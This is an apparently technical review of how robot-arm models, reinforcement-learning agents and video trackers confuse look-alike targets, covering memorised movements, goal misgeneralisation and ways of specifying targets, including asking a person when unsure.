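Vision-language-action models also control robot arms. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. The best models succeed in over 95% of trials, but the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. A model can therefore succeed either by finding the salad dressing or by repeating the movement that reached it in training.

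Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the scenes to separate these two possibilities. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed on empty air. The arm made nearly the same movement even when the instruction was a string of random letters. Just moving the object reduced the success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, from over 90% to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded in 38% of trials on one group of tasks.

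Grasping the soup is weaker evidence than it seems, since the model may pick the wrong object only because it always picks something, like a tracker that never reports absence. Every demonstration in training presumably contained the object named in the instruction, so the model had no examples of keeping the arm still.

Some models can refuse to pick up a look-alike, at least in simple scenes. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes BeTTER, a benchmark with several look-alike tests. In one, a red block replaced a red apple, and π0.5 correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials. But on a cluttered desk with an unfamiliar layout, all three models in the study often grabbed useful things such as a computer mouse when they should have collected rubbish.

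When a robot mistakes another object for its target, the error resembles a tracker's confusion between look-alikes. In an example from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model mistook an extra object on the table for the plate it was supposed to find. *TAG* (2026) attributes many failures in clutter to plausible grasps that land on the wrong object. It proposes comparing the model's planned movement with the one it would plan if the objects were erased from the image, and strengthening the difference.

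### Failed recognition or a memorised movement

A robot arm that reaches for the wrong object may have failed to recognise the right one, or it may be repeating a movement learned in training, with little regard to the image. A score far below chance is one sign of a learned movement. In another BeTTER test, the robot had to choose between a red and a blue object. A model that couldn't tell them apart should have been right about half the time, but one model, GR00T-N1.6, was right in only 5% of trials. In its training, "red" had always been paired with a downward movement, and it kept moving down after the red object had moved to the top.

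Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the possible habits more carefully. Suppose that in the soup task the soup always stands at place A and the butter at B, while in a different task the butter always stands at C. The table shows where the arm should go under each explanation:

| Test | Repeats the scene's usual movement | Goes to the named object's usual place | Finds the object |
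|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and butter swapped, soup requested | A | A | B |
| Nothing moved, butter requested | A | C | B |

Changing the request, unlike swapping the objects, can show which of the two habits a model has. When the request changed, three of the six models in the study (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) mostly repeated the scene's usual movement. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the named object's usual place.

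A general failure of recognition does not explain the habit in π0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the network's attention linked an object's name to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%, but the arm still usually returned to familiar places. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not follow the bottle.

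Attention alone doesn't prove that the network uses this information, so the team also blocked parts of the network. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. One goes through the image features, where the name can be matched with the object's current position, and the other goes directly from the words to the movement. In 200 trials with swapped objects, the results were:

| Route blocked | Trials in which the arm reached the moved object |
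|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The first route therefore helps the arm find the object, while the second steers it towards the object's old position. When the objects were in their usual positions, the arm still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Ordinary tests could not have revealed the conflict, because both routes led to the same spot.

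This suggests a correction that needs no retraining. If v is the movement the model plans, v_g the part that disappears when the image route is restricted, and v_d the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, the corrected movement is

v + 5v_g − v_d.

This removes the misleading part and keeps what identifies the target, much as DaSiamRPN subtracts distractors. The next table shows the effect in percent. The first column is the average over the original LIBERO tasks, and the other two come from tasks with swapped objects.

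| Model | Original tasks, success | Swapped, reaches the object first | Swapped, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 22.0 | 16.6 |
| π0.5 with the correction | 95.2 | 52.6 | 40.8 |
| RSS (needs extra training) | 96.6 | 78.8 | 54.8 |

The correction helped with milk, soup and butter but not with barbecue sauce, whose name did little to direct the model to the right bottle, so there was no useful signal to strengthen. The same model can fail on one object because it doesn't recognise it and on another because a habit overrides recognition, and the arm's movement looks much the same in both cases. The gain may be slightly inflated, since the team chose the factor of 5 partly on trials it later used for evaluation.

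How far the target has moved also affects the outcome. Without the correction, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30. The parts of the network that plan the movement attend mostly to objects near the gripper, especially through the camera on the robot's wrist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vision may adjust a movement without redirecting it. If so, once the arm has made its habitual movement to the target's old position, the wrist camera mainly shows whatever is there, and the robot uses that view to improve its grip on the wrong object.

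These are simulations, but in the study that introduced BeTTER, the researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a real arm. When they moved the target to an unfamiliar place, the arm reached for memorised coordinates instead. Memorisation is less surprising with so few demonstrations than it would be in a model trained on many layouts.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games.

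In CoinRun, the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication with the same result.

An agent that gets stuck has failed in a different way from one that pursues the wrong goal. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare p_agt(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ if it is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), the probability of that path if it is following a fixed rule without a goal. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ), its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 7% for one that wandered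 about. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

In the experiment closest to tracking, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Neither choice was wrong by the standard of its training, because the reward had always been both yellow and a line.

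More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In the 2022 replication, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reproduces the failure in other environments. The failing agents did well when the researchers scored them by the unintended goal, although training had never rewarded that goal directly.

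*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues either one. The result shows that this is possible but does not estimate how often it happens.

### Colour or shape?

Later work doesn't support reading the maze result as evidence that such agents generally prefer colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

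When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem. A computer image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can't easily detect a green line and goes for the gem. One that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and presumably picks the line because of its shape.

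Chance partly determined which color channel an agent relied on, since agents trained identically from different random starting values preferred different objects. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the original result.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object correctly predicted, in about 90% of new pairs, which object an agent would reach more often.

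Most of these agents had trained on two goals, one after the other, and the first goal still affected their choices. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's features equally until they add up to 4:

1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each.
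2. Training then switches to a red plus sign, which already has a value of 2 because it is red. Red and plus gain 1 each, so red is now worth 3 and plus is worth 1.
3. The red cross is now worth 3 + 2 = 5 and the red plus only 3 + 1 = 4, so the agent prefers its old goal.

The second stage contained no crosses, so their value did not fall. Red also gained some of the value that the plus shape would otherwise have gained. The full model lets some features gain value faster than others. Each training sequence was run with only one random seed. This is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, but the large number of sequences partly makes up for it.

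### Is a drifting tracker making the same mistake?

A robot that follows a stranger and an agent that collects the wrong object can both look competent, and they can fail for similar reasons. Many of SiamFC's training pairs contained no look-alike, and in training, the maze agent never had to choose between a yellow object and a line. Both kinds of failure became rarer when training included examples that distinguished the intended target from the alternatives, such as DaSiamRPN's negative pairs and the randomly placed coins.

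A tracker starts with the right target, because somebody has marked it, and loses it at a particular moment. If the user marks the target again, the tracker can follow it until the next difficult crossing. The maze agent has the wrong target from the start, so it will probably head for the gem again if someone restarts it. It needs further training or a different rule for choosing its target.

Drift can also occur with a good criterion. In cases like KeepTrack's two hands, the images may not contain enough information to tell the candidates apart, and better training examples can't supply it.

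The robot arms are more like the maze agent, since they go wrong from the start of a trial without first losing track of the target. But a wrong criterion doesn't fully describe π0.5's behaviour, because the model often had the information it needed and followed a stronger habit instead. Claims about what goal an agent has learned need the same care. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall" explained the behaviour equally well until Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable and the agent went through it.

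A tracker that updates its target description while following the wrong object can end up with the wrong description as well as the wrong location. If it has kept the first frame, it can still rebuild the description from that. The maze agent has no such record, because its training never determined whether colour or shape mattered.

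## Ways of specifying what a system should attend to

A box around a player in one frame could mean this player, anyone in this shirt, the shirt itself or whatever is at this spot. The box alone doesn't show which is meant, a problem usually called underdetermination. The maze agent that later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line had the same problem, because nothing in its training had separated colour from shape.

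### One box, four readings

Suppose a fixed camera films a football pitch, and someone draws a box around the only player in view, who is wearing a red shirt and standing by the corner flag. The table shows where a tracker should look later under each interpretation of the box.

| What happens | This player | Anyone in this shirt | The shirt | Whatever is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He stands by the flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
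| He walks to the centre circle | centre circle | centre circle | centre circle | empty grass by the flag |
| A teammate in red takes his place by the flag | centre circle | either man | centre circle | the teammate |
| He leaves his shirt on the bench and plays on in a white one | the man in white | the teammate | the bench | the teammate |

A user who marks a footballer in one frame of a video could mean that player, any player who looks like him, the shirt he is wearing, or that spot on the pitch. If the tracker follows him to the centre circle, that rules out only the spot. When a teammate in the same kit arrives, we can test whether the tracker follows any player who looks like him. We can tell whether it is following the player or the shirt only when he changes shirts. Ordinary footage probably contains many walks and few changes of shirt, so a tracker can do well for a long time while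 following something nobody intended.

Extra boxes help only if they come from moments when the readings pick out different targets. A hundred boxes from the walk to the centre circle would still leave three readings open, whereas adding a single box around the man in white to the original would rule out every reading except "this player".

Many trackers combine these readings. SiamFC's embedding mostly captures features such as the target's shirt, and its window favours the target's last location, so in effect it searches for something in that shirt near that location.

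*CASE* (Tsai, Lin and Wang, 2026) tests how well a system can infer its target from a few examples. The system receives still images with boxes around the examples and has to outline everything of the intended kind in a new image. Given one example, SAM 3 reached an average IoU of 56% when the target was an ordinary category with similar neighbours, such as dogs among cats and sheep, but only 20% when an attribute mattered, as with red cars among cars of other colours. With five examples, the figures were 62% and 25%. Some of the difficulty with attributes comes from subtle colours and doubtful labels, but more examples of red cars clearly do little to convey that the colour matters.

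### What each kind of specification fixes

Users can also specify a target with clicks, further views or words. All of these leave some way in for a look-alike:

| Specification | What it fixes | How a look-alike can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Box in one frame | a rectangle, including some background | it resembles the contents of the box |
| Mask in one frame | the target's exact pixels | it has similar pixels in a later frame |
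| Positive and negative clicks | points inside and outside the target | it comes into view after the user has clicked |
| Several views | a range of the target's appearances | it resembles any one of the views |
| Text description | properties that words can express | it has the same properties |
| Category prompt, as in SAM 3 | a kind of object | it belongs to the kind, so it is a correct answer |
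| Description plus first sighting | one individual in one frame, and some properties | it fits the words, or it resembles the first view and the tracker ignores the words |

The same box can have different effects in different systems. Carion and colleagues explain that a box around one dog makes SAM 2 segment that dog, while SAM 3's category mode uses the box as an example and segments every dog in the picture.

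Clicks mainly define how far the target extends. In tests on 37 datasets, SAM 3's average IoU rose from 66% with one click to 81% with three and 85% with five. A negative click on a neighbouring player marks those pixels as outside the target in that frame, but does not describe the neighbour for later frames.

Words can also be ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Carion and colleagues had three people label each phrase in one of their test sets, and count a prediction as right if it agrees with any of the three. A picture conveys a category better than a phrase does. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, SAM 3 scored 58.8 out of 100 with a phrase, 76.8 with one example box and 78.1 with both. But this test rewards finding every object of a kind, whereas a tracker following one of two players in red needs to find only that player.

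### A description plus a first sighting

Adding a description to the marked first frame looks like the most complete option in the table, and *DISTRACT* tests whether trackers use the description. It gave each of five trackers a correct box or point in the first frame and one of four texts: a generic instruction, a description from another video, a description of the target, or a description of the distractor.

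Only two trackers, Molmo2 and JointNLT, responded clearly to the meaning of the text. On MeViS, a set of videos with descriptions of movement, replacing the target's description with the distractor's cut the share of frames on target by 8 percentage points for Molmo2 and 14 for JointNLT. In crowded street footage, JointNLT's share fell by 27 points, but the team had added cases there in which the wrong text had already misled Molmo2.

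The description had no reliable effect on the other three trackers (UVLTrack, MMTrack and DUTrack). Even with the right description, they were on target in only 62% to 68% of frames, which left plenty of room for improvement. In UVLTrack and MMTrack, a simple classifier could tell from some internal layers which description the tracker had received, but it could no longer do so reliably just before the tracker chose a location.

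Ignoring text protects a tracker from misleading descriptions but also keeps it from benefiting from good ones. Using text is risky too, even when the description is correct. On sports videos, JointNLT was on target 11 points less often with the correct description than with an unrelated one, and *DISTRACT* does not establish why.

The VOT Challenge website announced a separate 2026 contest, VOTSr2026, for tracking by description, with winners due in July. Its usual contest, which starts from a mask, continued alongside it.

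### Two criteria of sameness

A specification must also define what makes an object in a later frame the same as the original target. It can require matching features, such as the right face, shirt or markings, or it can require continuity, meaning an unbroken path through space and time from the object in the first frame. When the player in the example changes his shirt, matching the red shirt picks out his teammate, while continuity picks out the player himself, now in white.

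*Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) describes a detector that relies on features alone. For each frame it computes

b̂ₜ = f(Iₜ, q),

where Iₜ is the current frame, q is a fixed written description and b̂ₜ is the predicted box. The detector stores nothing between frames, so a mistake in one frame can't affect the next. But if two players fit "player in red", it has no record of which one it chose a moment ago and may jump back and forth between them.

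Continuity can specify a target that has no distinctive features. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn demonstrated this in experiments on people published in 1988. In a typical experiment of this kind, a screen shows eight to twelve objects, and a brief difference in colour marks some of them as targets. All the objects then look identical and move unpredictably for several seconds before participants point out the targets. People can do this for several targets at once, although nothing in the final picture distinguishes a target from a distractor.

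Pylyshyn proposed that the mind has a small, fixed set of pointers that stay attached to objects without describing them. Later results count against a fixed number, because accuracy falls gradually as the number of targets grows, and the limit varies with the objects' spacing and speed.

People fail at this task in some of the same situations as trackers:

- They lose targets that come too close to distractors or move too fast.
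- They lose them when other objects pass through the same places in quick succession. In one experiment, people couldn't follow three targets if objects visited each location more than three times a second, even when the objects moved fairly slowly.
- They have trouble following one end of a dumbbell shape, which resembles the problem of internal distractors.

People also lose track of which target is which. Pylyshyn gave four identical targets different names or starting corners. Continuity let people pick out the four targets at the end, but they were poor at matching each one to its name or corner.

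People apparently don't track moving objects the way a Kalman filter would, by predicting where each one will go next. Several studies found evidence against this kind of extrapolation, and predictable paths seem to help only when people track one or two targets.

Continuity is no longer a reliable guide for a tracker when its view of the target is blocked. If a player in red walks behind a stand and two men in red come out, a continuous path could connect him to either, and only features can distinguish them. Continuity also makes a mistake hard to notice, because the distractor's path is smooth from the moment the tracker switches to it. A sensible rule might be to rely on continuity while the target is in clear view, rely on features after an absence, and treat a conflict between them as a reason for doubt.

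### State what the target is not

Besides a picture of the target, a good specification should rule out likely distractors, preserve the user's original instruction, let the system report that the target is absent or that it is unsure, and state when to ask a person, although each of these additions has drawbacks.

Specifying what to exclude can rule out an interpretation that positive examples allow. For example, marking a box around a blue car as negative rules out "any car" as the target. The contrastive scores in the two-runner example worked similarly.

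However, negative examples help only if the system can use them correctly. When Tsai and colleagues added negative boxes to unmodified SAM 3, its average IoU with one example fell from 30.6% to 18.6%. In a separate test that varied only the number of negatives, IoU fell from 23.7% with none to 7.6% with all of them. SAM 3 often suppressed the target along with the things it was supposed to exclude.

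Tsai and colleagues then trained a small add-on of 1.1 million parameters, leaving the rest of SAM 3 unchanged. With the add-on, negative boxes raised the IoU from 28.5% to 35.8%. On a standard test with one positive example and no negatives, however, the add-on lowered the IoU from 66.6% to 61.6%. With five positive examples, it raised the IoU from 71.8% to 74.8%.

Training also benefits from negative phrases, which name something plausible but absent from the picture. Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of these phrases per image. The model's score for judging whether an object is present rose from 0.44 with none to 0.68 with 30, where 1 is perfect.

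The main objection to negative examples is that they are as ambiguous as positive ones. A negative box around the target's teammate could exclude only that man or everyone in red, including the target. If the two look identical, any exclusion based on appearance excludes both. "Not the man who is by the flag now" separates them, but only while the system can follow both men without a break. The user also can't exclude a distractor that hasn't appeared yet.

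### Keep the original specification unchanged

A tracker that overwrites the user's instruction can no longer check later frames against it. DUTrack normally replaces the user's description with one it generates from the current frame. After an identity switch, the new text would presumably describe the distractor. *DISTRACT* had to turn off these text updates to test the tracker.

SAM 3's tracker keeps the first frame in memory permanently, as Čížek and colleagues note, but additions to the tracker can weaken this protection. *Report of the 5th PVUW Challenge* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes OAMVOS, which combines SAM 3 with DAM4SAM's memory for distractors and came second in the contest's MOSE track. SAM 3 limits how many reference frames it uses at once, so newer distractor frames could displace the first frame. The OAMVOS team therefore reserved a place for the first frame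 and slightly raised the limit.

Some systems separate choosing a target from following it. One contest in *Perception Test 2026* (2026) requires a system to track the objects that answer a question about a video. Both prize-winning systems used a large vision-language model to decide which objects were meant and a model from the SAM family to help locate them. The runner-up then corrected the coordinates of its bounding boxes but never changed which objects they belonged to. This prevents the corrections from causing an identity switch, but it also makes a wrong first choice permanent.

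*ReferTrack* (2026) connects selection and tracking more closely. Its robot picks the described person from a list of candidates, then stores that person's past bounding boxes and uses them to guide tracking. This gives the tracking continuity, but if the robot picks the wrong person, it would presumably store that person's boxes too.

However, the original specification can be wrong or out of date. DistractAttack did the most damage when it altered only the first frame. An egg no longer looks like its first view after somebody cracks it, and "the player by the corner flag" no longer describes a player who has walked away. Keeping the original separate from what the tracker learns later lets a person inspect and replace it without picking it out from hundreds of stored predictions, but it doesn't settle which to trust when they disagree.

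### Permit "absent" and "unsure"

A system that must always choose something will choose a look-alike when the target isn't there. Several contests in 2026 tested this with descriptions that match nothing in the video, where the right answer is an empty mask in every frame. *Agreement-Based Audio-Visual Segmentation* (2026) reports the same rule for a contest with spoken descriptions.

The false descriptions can be close to the truth. One video shows a small monkey climbing onto an adult, while the description has the adult lifting it. In another, a dog runs without the slip and fall described. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Target-Existence Verification and Learned Mask Geometry Refinement* that a system tends to accept such a description once it has found a plausible animal.

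The system that won the written-description track at the 2026 LSVOS contest first turns the description into a short phrase such as "monkey". SAM 3.1 then outlines everything that fits the phrase, and three large multimodal models choose among the candidates. The system can also answer that there is no target. It rejected all 38 false descriptions in a practice set, but only 29 of 36 on the contest's hidden test.

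Lee and colleagues then added a separate check. The three models process the whole video again without access to the earlier verdict and test every part of the description, including the order of events and who does what to whom. This raised the number of correct rejections to 34.

The table compares these results with those that *The 1st Winner for 5th PVUW MeViS-Text Challenge* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports from the PVUW contest earlier in the year. The two contests used different test sets. "Accepted" means only that the system drew a mask for a description that had a target. The mask could still be on the wrong object, which a separate score penalises.

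| System | False descriptions rejected | True descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LSVOS winner, before the separate check | 80.6% | 97.8% |
| LSVOS winner, with the check | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| PVUW, first place | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| PVUW, second place | 100% | 96.5% |
| PVUW, third place | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| PVUW, sixth place | 84.6% | 96.8% |

The PVUW percentages fit a test with only 26 false descriptions, so the first- and second-placed teams probably differ by just one rejected description. The second-placed team rejected every false description but missed more real targets than either of the other top-three teams. According to Liu and colleagues, its system reported that a target was absent only if two large models independently agreed.

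Lee and colleagues' check improved both columns because it could also restore candidates that the first stage had wrongly dropped. It reports absence only if something in the video contradicts the description. Their system can label a case "unresolved", but the contest accepts only masks, so the system has to turn that label into a mask or an empty answer.

OAMVOS applies a similar idea within a video. When its tracking becomes unreliable, it follows several possibilities at once, each with its own memory. One possibility can be that the target is absent. It returns to normal tracking only after later frames confirm one of these possibilities, so a doubtful mask doesn't immediately enter the main memory.

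Judging separately whether an object is present can make a system slightly worse at finding and outlining it. SAM 3 has a component that only estimates whether the requested object is in the picture. In a test by Carion and colleagues, adding this component raised the score for judging presence from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the score for finding and outlining objects that were present from 65.4 to 63.4.

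The strongest reason for caution is that systems can easily overuse the answers "absent" and "unsure". SAM Tracker kept its drift rate low in the 2023 VOT contest partly by reporting visible targets as missing. These contests also test a different kind of absence than the football example does. A video can show that nothing matches "the monkey that the adult lifts", but if the target leaves and a man with the same build and shirt walks in, nothing in the picture conflicts with the description.

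### Say when to ask a person

A person can supply what the original specification left out. Carion and colleagues simulated this by giving SAM 3 a phrase and then adding example boxes, positive for objects it had missed and negative for ones it had wrongly included. Three boxes raised its main score by 21.6 points over the phrase alone, and boxes beyond the fourth added little. A few corrections can therefore help a lot, although this test concerned categories in still images.

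The simulated user had an advantage over a real one because its corrections came from the known right answers. The test therefore measured how much a correction helps once somebody has found the mistake. With a robot or a live camera, the system also has to decide when to interrupt the user.

That decision depends on costs. If p is the probability that the system is about to follow the wrong object, it should ask when

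p × (cost of following the wrong object) > cost of asking,

assuming the person answers correctly. If a wrong choice is 20 times as costly as a question, the system should ask whenever p exceeds 5%. A robot carrying medicine should therefore ask far more often than a football camera.

The best time for a system to ask what the user meant is when the possible readings of the instruction start to pick out different targets and the user can still answer. In the football example, this is when the teammate in red arrives, because both men are in view and the user can point to one. After they have crossed behind a stand, the user may not know which man is which either.

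Holmberg's system calls a stronger model when the choice between identities is close, and it could ask a person in the same way. But most of those calls changed nothing, and a person who gets several unnecessary questions for every useful one may start answering carelessly or turn the questions off.

A harder problem is that the system has to estimate p, the probability that it is following the wrong target. After a clean switch to a look-alike, it may put p at 1% and never send a question. The specification could instead list events that always trigger a question, such as a second person in the same uniform coming close to the target or the target returning after a long absence. This rule doesn't depend on the system's estimate of p, but in a hospital where everyone wears the same uniform, it would trigger questions all day.
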